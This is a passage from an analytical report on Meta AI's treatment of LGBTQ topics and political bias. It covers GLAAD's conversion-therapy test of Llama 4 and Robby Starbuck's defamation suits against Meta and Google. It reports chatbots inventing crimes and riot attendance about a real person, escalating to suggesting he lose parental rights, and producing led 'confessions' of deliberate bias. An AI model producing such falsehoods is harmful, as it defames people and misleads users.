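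GLAAD's argument is stronger when it rests on who wrote the suggestion than when it rests on the wording of the policy. Evelyn Douek, who studies platforms' regulation of speech at Stanford Law School, told Reuters that allowing a user to post troubling material differs from producing it. In GLAAD's test, Meta's own product wrote the suggestion for a user who had asked for help. Meta removes offers of conversion therapy that other people post, so it has little reason to let its chatbot refer users to the people making those offers.

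### GLAAD's argument about accuracy

GLAAD objected mainly to the idea of balance itself. It told Axios that "both-sidesism" puts "junk-science" on the same level as established facts, which "legitimizes harmful falsehoods". Whether conversion therapy works or harms people is a factual question. If the evidence points strongly one way, an answer that gives both positions equal weight misrepresents it. In its 2026 report, GLAAD therefore treats following medical consensus as a requirement of basic accuracy and product safety rather than a political choice.

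Most major medical organisations condemn attempts to "treat" homosexuality, as PolitiFact reported when it checked the claims about mental illness that Meta began to allow in January 2025. Woodhull Freedom Foundation's *Does Conversion Therapy Work* (2026), a research summary from an advocacy group, links conversion therapy to depression, anxiety, trauma and suicidality. It cites 2025 research by the Trevor Project that associates even religious and counselling-based forms with higher rates of suicide attempts.

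These are associations, and people who enter conversion therapy may already be more distressed than others, so the figures don't measure exactly how much harm the therapy does. But no one should suggest a treatment to a person in distress without evidence that it works. The foundation also notes that much conversion therapy takes place outside licensed mental health care, where many state restrictions do not apply. Referrals to ex-gay organisations could easily lead users to this unlicensed therapy.

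GLAAD's president, Sarah Kate Ellis, went further in the letter that opens the 2026 report, writing that "neutrality is no longer an option". In context, this is mostly a demand that companies take active steps to make their products safe, and does not necessarily mean that a chatbot should take GLAAD's side in every dispute. But Ellis also objects to training data that presents "issues of equal rights as 'controversial'", and the argument from accuracy does not support that objection. Many people disagree about what the law should say on transgender athletes, for example, and an answer that denied this would be wrong about public opinion, whichever position is morally right.

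### The case for describing contested views

People with very different beliefs use Meta AI, and many have good reasons to ask about views that GLAAD rejects. A teenager whose parents have proposed conversion therapy may want to know why their parents believe in it. A student writing about state bans needs to know the arguments against the bans. A model that only condemned conversion therapy would be of little use to either of them.

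GLAAD's description of the industry also supports caution about who decides which questions are settled. It warns that a few foundation models, the general-purpose models that other companies build on, power thousands of applications. Leanna Garfield, who works on GLAAD's social media safety programme, said in GO Magazine's *AI Is Failing LGBTQ+ People by Recommending Conversion Therapy and Storing Private Questions* that a single bias from training can therefore spread across the whole online ecosystem. A mistake that an advocacy group or medical association persuades a developer to build in can spread the same way.

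Medical associations have made such a mistake on this subject. A chatbot built to follow medical consensus before 1973, when American psychiatrists stopped classifying homosexuality as a disorder, would have told gay users that they were ill and left out the gay activists who disagreed. GLAAD also has an interest in the outcome. It asks developers to consult LGBTQ organisations, recommends that they pay outside groups for sustained work, and says the AI industry needs its expertise.

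These are good reasons not to let GLAAD, or any other single organisation, decide when a question is settled, but they are a much weaker defence of Llama 4's answer. The user in GLAAD's test had asked for help, not an account of a debate, and medical bodies, not just GLAAD, judge conversion therapy to be harmful. A model can report their judgement, explain the evidence behind it and describe who disagrees, which leaves room for the consensus to change. It can also help a religious user who wants to live by a faith that forbids gay relationships, without suggesting that therapy will change who they are attracted to.

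### Facts, disputed evidence and choices of words

Meta promised to present both sides of a "contentious issue" but did not define the term. Some politically contentious questions have a well-supported answer and others have no factual answer, so the right kind of balance depends on the question.

| Example | What is in dispute | What an accurate answer would do |
|---|---|---|
| Does conversion therapy change sexual orientation? | Very little among major medical organisations | Say that they reject it, and present supporters' beliefs as beliefs |
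| Do puberty blockers help minors with gender dysphoria? | The strength of the evidence and how doctors should act on it | Describe the disagreement and the quality of the studies |
| Which pronoun should a writer use for a transgender person? | Values and the meaning of words | Explain the conventions and the reasons people give for them |

Gender dysphoria is distress over a mismatch between a person's gender identity and their sex. In 2024 the Cass Review, commissioned by England's health service, found the evidence for puberty blockers and hormones in minors to be weak. The Endocrine Society, a professional body for hormone specialists, stood by its guideline supporting these treatments. Presenting both positions is therefore accurate, and a model that gave only one would misinform parents. Olson counts mischaracterisations of transgender healthcare as part of a wider wave of disinformation.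 Some claims about this care are plainly false, but doubts about the quality of the evidence on minors are not.

Research can show how people react to being misgendered, but it cannot show that the belief that pronouns should follow sex is a factual error. A chatbot cannot easily stay out of this dispute, because it has to use some pronoun when it writes about someone. Using the person's own pronouns is a reasonable default, and users can choose differently in their own drafts. Gender-critical users would say, correctly, that this default takes a side, but the opposite default does too.

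### Evidence on Llama and transgender people

GLAAD's prompt was about same-sex attraction, so the result is not evidence of how Llama 4 treats gender identity. The main figure for an earlier Meta model in GLAAD's 2026 report is also about gay people. It comes from a 2024 UNESCO study in which Llama 2 produced negative content about gay people in about 70% of cases and OpenAI's GPT-2 did so in about 60%.

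Llama 2 is two generations older than Llama 4. GLAAD acknowledges that the models are old, but argues that companies disclose too little for outsiders to tell whether the problem persists. In Meta's case, however, researchers can check by downloading Llama 4 and running UNESCO's prompts on it.

*Gay Group Has A Problem With Your AI*, from the conservative Daily Caller News Foundation, makes a similar complaint about GLAAD's evidence. It points out that GPT-2 dates from 2019 and that a violent quotation attributed to the companion app Replika comes from anonymous Reddit posts that leave out what the user had typed. Both criticisms are fair and are a reason not to treat GLAAD's examples as a measure of current models. The article does not dispute what Llama 4 wrote about conversion therapy.

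GLAAD offers less evidence on transgender people specifically. Its report quotes a warning from the Oxford Internet Institute that a model which rigidly associates "woman" with a uterus or oestrogen could give a transgender woman harmful medical advice, but includes no results for Llama 4. Olson mentioned "a little bit of testing" on the false claim that transgender people are especially prone to terrorism, which xAI's Grok presented as true. She did not say how many times the test was run or give a result for a Meta model.

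None of this evidence shows how often Llama 4 or Meta AI misgenders people. A tester could measure that by giving the model many short biographies that state a person's pronouns, asking for a summary of each, and counting pronoun errors separately for transgender people and others. Running the same biographies through Llama 3.3 would show whether the rate changed when Meta set out to reduce political bias.

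## Robby Starbuck's lawsuit and his role as adviser on AI bias

On April 29, 2025, eight days after GLAAD published its test, the conservative activist Robby Starbuck sued Meta over false claims its chatbot had made about him. Starbuck, a former Hollywood music video director who lives in Tennessee, became widely known in 2024 for online campaigns against companies with many conservative customers, such as Harley-Davidson, Tractor Supply and John Deere. He attacked their diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programmes, their support for Pride marches and their climate policies, and took credit when some cut back. He told CNN he wanted companies to be "neutral" on social issues, as Duffy reported in *Right-wing activist Robby Starbuck joins Meta as an AI advisor*.

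Starbuck has taken strong positions on those issues himself. According to The Advocate, he has called the display of pride flags "grooming and indoctrination" and backed the unsupported idea that trans people transition to assault women in bathrooms. He and his wife also made a documentary claiming that toxic chemicals cause children to identify as LGBTQ+.

### The false claims and Meta's response

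The most detailed account of the dispute is Starbuck's complaint, *Starbuck v Meta* (2025). It gives only his side, and Meta settled before a court could test it. But Meta apologised for the chatbot's errors and is not known to have defended anything it said about him as true.

On August 5, 2024, an X account called WilkinsHarley.Com replied to Starbuck with a screenshot of an answer from Meta AI. The account belonged to a Harley-Davidson dealer, according to The Verge Today. The chatbot, which then ran on Llama 3.1, had said Starbuck was at the riot of January 6, 2021, when Donald Trump's supporters stormed the US Capitol, and had linked him to QAnon, a far-right conspiracy theory. Starbuck says he was at home in Tennessee that day and had publicly dismissed QAnon in 2020. When he questioned the chatbot himself, it also said he had a misdemeanour arrest, was a white nationalist and had spoken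 at rallies held by the far-right activist Nick Fuentes.

Starbuck alerted Zuckerberg and other executives on X the same day, and his lawyers wrote to Meta's legal department. They asked for an apology, a correction, an explanation and compensation. He had taken these demands from Meta AI, which he had asked what a company should do in such a case. The complaint describes what followed:

- **August 8, 2024:** Meta's outside lawyer replied that the company was investigating.
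- **August 9:** An email from Facebook's support address denied understanding how Meta "may be responsible for this content" and suggested contacting whoever had posted it.
- **August 23:** The lawyer said Meta had made "enhancements", pointed to the chatbot's disclaimer about inaccurate answers, and added that other companies' AI tools had given similar ones. Meta considered the matter closed.
- **December 4:** Meta AI was still placing Starbuck at the riot when a relative and a colleague asked about him.
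- **April 2025:** The text chatbot now declined questions that named Starbuck. But when he asked who had changed DEI policy at IBM, Walmart and Tractor Supply, it named him, and in its next answer it repeated the January 6 claim.
- **April 21:** The chatbot's voice feature told a colleague that Starbuck had pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour over January 6 and had promoted Holocaust denial.

The support email was written as if a user had posted the chatbot's answer. Section 230, a US law, generally protects platforms from liability for what their users write. Meta's own product had generated this text, so Starbuck's lawyers argued that the law did not apply. No court ruled on that argument in this case.

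The repeated claims in December probably damaged Meta's legal position more than the original error did. A public figure who sues for defamation in the United States must prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. By December, Starbuck and his lawyers had notified Meta seven times.

Starbuck asked the chatbot's voice feature whether, given its earlier claims about him, he was fit to be around children. In reply to this leading question, the chatbot built on its own false statements and said that authorities "should consider removing parental rights" from him. Starbuck sued only over statements about January 6 and a criminal record, not over that answer or the QAnon and white nationalist claims.

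Starbuck sued in Delaware Superior Court, estimating his damages at more than $5 million and also seeking punitive damages. His evidence that Meta AI had harmed him was weaker than his evidence that its statements were false. For example, he said several companies had refused him home and car insurance, but he offered only his belief that they had relied on Meta AI. He also quoted the chatbot's opinion that such a lie could amount to actual malice and called this a concession. That opinion is not reliable evidence of Meta's state of mind, since the chatbot also invents criminal records.

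Meta's tone changed after Starbuck sued. Kaplan called the situation "unacceptable", according to Fox Business' *Robby Starbuck sues Meta, claiming AI chatbot defamed him*. Meta also apologised, as The Blaze reported in *Meta apologizes after anti-DEI reporter files multimillion-dollar lawsuit over false claims*. A spokesperson told Fortune that Meta had "already released updates" to its models and would release more.

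### The terms of the settlement

Meta and Starbuck settled on August 8, 2025. Starbuck became a consultant to Meta's Product Policy team to help reduce political bias and hallucinations (false statements that a language model presents as fact). Kaplan and Starbuck said in a joint statement that Meta had made "tremendous strides" on accuracy and bias "since engaging on these important issues with Robby", and that they would work together "in the coming months". Fox Business published the full text in *Robby Starbuck, Meta settle lawsuit over AI chatbot defamation claim*.

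The statement included no figures. Part of Meta's progress on bias cannot be due to Starbuck's advice, because Meta published its bias results for Llama 4 on April 5, more than three weeks before he sued. In the complaint, he accused Meta of having "no interest in working with Mr. Starbuck in good faith", so any collaboration that produced those strides must have taken place mostly between the end of April and early August.

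Starbuck describes in the complaint what he had hoped to negotiate in August 2024. The known outcome covers only part of it.

| What Starbuck wanted | What Meta's apology and the joint statement offered |
|---|---|
| An easy way to report false claims about a person | Nothing specific |
| A study of how and why Meta AI hallucinates | Joint work to reduce hallucinations |
| Public acknowledgement of the error and the remedy | An apology, but no account of a specific remedy |
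| Bipartisan checks on training data, open to independent review | An advisory role for Starbuck |
| A correction that did not remove him from the chatbot's answers | Nothing specific |

Duffy reported that Meta declined to comment on the financial terms, whether it was paying Starbuck for his advice, or whether it had other advisers of this kind. Starbuck did not give a figure either, and told CNBC on the day of the settlement that "the big focus for us is really fixing this". In the same interview he said he had spoken with Meta's managers and engineers about how they train models, according to Eulerpool's *Meta agrees with Robby Starbuck on collaboration for politically neutral AI* (2025). Neither side has said whether he can see training data, how long the role lasts, or whether Meta must respond to his recommendations.

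Meta had legal reasons both to fight and to settle. In May 2025, a Georgia court had ruled for OpenAI against Walters, who had sued over false statements by ChatGPT. The court found no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known the answer would probably be false, according to Adams (2026) in *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, a later ruling in Starbuck's case against Google. But Starbuck had warned Meta repeatedly, so Meta could not count on the same defence. An advisory role also gave him something close to what he says he wanted before he sued.

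### Two different faults

The settlement joined two problems, false claims about a person and political slant, which need different tests and probably different remedies. The claim that Starbuck took part in the riot is a factual error, and a single answer is enough to show it. A model that is balanced on taxes and abortion could still invent a criminal record for someone. Political slant is a pattern across many answers, and it can exist even if every sentence is true, for instance when a model regularly leaves out one side's best arguments.

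Preventing false answers can make a chatbot more biased. Meta's block on Starbuck's name stopped false written answers to questions that used the name. But if the chatbot still answered questions about comparable progressive activists, its refusals were unequal, which Meta counts as bias.

Starbuck wanted checks on training data because he believed that biased data could lead a model to produce more falsehoods about one political side. This is plausible, because the training text may describe a conservative filmmaker who was politically active in 2021 in much the same way as people who did film inside the Capitol. But the same mechanism could produce false stories about arrests at left-wing protests.

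Starbuck's case concerns one person, so it cannot show whether the chatbot makes such errors more often about conservatives. A tester could check by choosing 200 conservative and 200 progressive activists of similar fame, none with a criminal record, and asking the chatbot whether each had ever been arrested. If it falsely reported arrests equally often for both groups, the problem would be general inaccuracy. A clearly higher rate for conservatives would support Starbuck.

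The voice feature showed some signs of slant, since it advised employers to prefer candidates "with more inclusive values". But it gave this advice after falsely accusing Starbuck of crimes and Holocaust denial, so it is unclear what it would have advised if its information had been accurate.

### Reactions to the appointment

LGBTQ organisations objected to Starbuck himself more than to the idea of an adviser on bias. Eric Bloem of the Human Rights Campaign Foundation, a US LGBTQ rights group, accused him of "spreading disinformation and denying the very existence of transgender people", according to PinkNews' *New anti-DEI Meta AI advisor Robby Starbuck accused of 'peddling lies'* (2025). Heidi Beirich, co-founder of the Global Project Against Hate and Extremism, said he "peddles lies and pushes extremism".

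Beirich was speaking to The Guardian. *Meta AI adviser spreads disinformation about shootings, vaccines and trans people* (Wilson, 2025), published there two months after the settlement, examined Starbuck's public claims. GO Magazine lists others, including a baseless theory that a COVID-19 vaccine killed the actor Matthew Perry and the claim that the pesticide atrazine makes children LGBTQ+. In laboratory research, atrazine has feminised some male frogs, but that is not evidence about children's sexual orientation or gender identity.

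Starbuck called the Guardian article "an attempted hit job meant to punish Meta" and said he had not made the statements on Meta's behalf. He described his role as making AI "fair for everyone, regardless of their views", and said he held the same views as the party that had won the popular vote. Popular support is a good reason for a chatbot to describe conservative opinions fairly, but it doesn't make a claim about vaccines true. Hotspots Magazine reported that Meta did not comment further.

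Climate campaigners raised a similar objection, because Starbuck had told CNN in 2024 that people have "very little control" over the climate. DeSmog's *Meta Put a Climate Change Denier in Charge of Fighting AI Bias* warns of a surge of climate disinformation on Meta's platforms. That overstates the known scope of his job, which is to advise on AI models. The joint statement does not give him a say over which posts Meta removes.

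There is a reasonable case for appointing someone like Starbuck. Leading models tend to lean left, and a company whose staff lean the same way may not notice. He also knows from experience how badly Meta handled a complaint about a serious error. GLAAD itself wants AI developers to consult advocacy groups, so it can hardly object to Meta taking advice from an advocate, only to the quality of that advice.

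The critics are mostly right on that point. Being the victim of a false claim qualifies Starbuck to explain what went wrong, but not to judge what a model should say about medicine or transgender people. His record on factual claims is especially a problem because the job includes reducing hallucinations. He would be easier to defend as one of several advisers with different views, working with researchers who publish their tests. That would also be closer to the bipartisan system he says he wanted. Starbuck told Fox News Digital that he would be "a voice for conservatives", and Meta has named nobody to a matching role for progressives or LGBTQ users.

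### The federal order on "woke AI"

President Trump signed the order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* on July 23, 2025, sixteen days before the settlement. It bars federal agencies from buying AI "infused with partisan bias or ideological agendas" (quoted by Duffy) and says models should prioritise historical accuracy and scientific inquiry. Among the concepts it criticises is "transgenderism", a word Meta had also put in its posting rules in January. It also criticises a model that put avoiding misgendering above preventing a nuclear apocalypse. It does not specify which pronouns a model should use or what it should say about transgender healthcare.

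The order's two aims can conflict. An evidence-based answer from a model will include the fact that major medical bodies do not treat being transgender as a mental illness, and an official who regards the whole subject as ideology might call that answer biased. Duffy reports that experts have said it will be tricky to decide what counts as bias.

The order concerns government purchasing, so it could bind Meta only where the company supplied models to federal agencies, and it did not cover the version of Meta AI that the public uses. But it gave every developer hoping for government business a reason to look less left-leaning, and a conservative adviser on bias might help with that.

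Considerable circumstantial evidence suggests that this is why Meta appointed Starbuck, but it remains an inference. Meta had promoted Kaplan, a prominent Republican, put the Trump ally Dana White on its board and ended its fact-checking partnerships. It had also agreed in January to pay $25 million to settle Trump's lawsuit over the suspension of his accounts. Ecarma (2026) recalls in *How Fox News learned to love Meta* that when Kaplan appeared on Fox & Friends that month, a host told him Meta would have to "re-establish trust" with conservatives.

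The complaint contains more direct evidence. On April 4, 2025, Henry Rogers, identified there as Meta's head of public policy, messaged Starbuck to ask for help publicizing some of the company's policy changes. Meta therefore saw him as a useful way to reach conservatives before he sued, and more than three months before Trump signed the order. But the message was about publicity, not AI training, and no public document shows that Meta chose him as an adviser to please the administration. Meta's interest in ending a lawsuit it might have lost is enough to explain the choice, though it may have had both motives.

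### The Google case

Starbuck sued Google in the same Delaware court on October 22, 2025, less than three months after settling with Meta. He listed 22 false statements by Google's AI tools, most of them about sexual misconduct or crimes. Four again placed him at the January 6 riot. This gives some support to Meta's claim that other chatbots made the same error, although Google's alleged statements came a year later.

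On July 24, 2026, Judge Adams refused to dismiss Starbuck's case against Google. The ruling does not establish that Google defamed anyone, because at this stage a Delaware court accepts the plaintiff's factual allegations and asks only whether he could possibly win. Google argued that Starbuck had not shown who received the statements, that its disclaimers warned users about errors, and that he had not adequately alleged malice or damages. It did not argue that the statements were true.

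Much of Starbuck's case rests on two supposed admissions in the output of Google's AI. One was that it had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users, and the other was that it had a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives disliked. Adams called the theory of deliberate bias sensational but would not rule it out before the two sides had exchanged evidence. Calvert (2026) discussed the theory in *Defamation by AI Hallucination*, a commentary for the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank. Both admissions are probably hallucinations too. A chatbot normally has no access to a count of other people's conversations or to its developers' intentions, and it can easily produce a confession if a user's questions suggest one.

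The exchange of evidence in Starbuck's lawsuit against Google may still show what the company's staff knew after he complained and what they could have done about it. Meta's settlement kept the equivalent information about Meta AI out of court.

### Changes at Meta by late 2026

Starbuck promised in August 2025 to say more about his role "after we complete our work". Most coverage of that role dates from the following two months. Neither he nor Meta appears to have published what he recommended or what Meta changed, and no change to Llama or Muse can be traced to his advice.

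Meta announced on October 20, 2026, that Kaplan, who issued the joint statement with Starbuck, would stay through the November midterm elections and leave in 2027, after more than 15 years at the company. *Joel Kaplan leaves Meta* (Newton, 2026) credits him with a leading role in pushing Meta to the right. Associates quoted in *Joel Kaplan leaving Meta after 15 years as policy chief* (Allen, 2026) describe him instead as a consistent defender of free expression, even when that was unpopular.

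*Meta shifts policy chief ahead of US midterm elections* (Hoffman, 2026) reports the announcement alongside forecasts of large Democratic gains. The timing suggests Meta was preparing for a less friendly Congress, but Meta has not given that as the reason.

The new policy team is nominally bipartisan. Of the seven appointees Hutchinson (2026) lists in *Meta hires bipartisan political team*, three worked for Democrats, including former aides to Representative Jim Clyburn and Secretary of State John Kerry, and four for Republicans. But the two executives taking on more of Meta's policy work as Kaplan leaves, president Dina Powell McCormick and chief legal officer C.J. Mahoney, both served in the Trump administration, as Dina (2026) and Allen report. In *Die neuen Powerplayer bei Meta*, Rudl (2026) stresses the new leadership's excellent contacts with the Trump government and links them mainly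 to Meta's need for political support for its AI infrastructure. Allen's account of who will take over Kaplan's duties does not mention Starbuck or AI bias.
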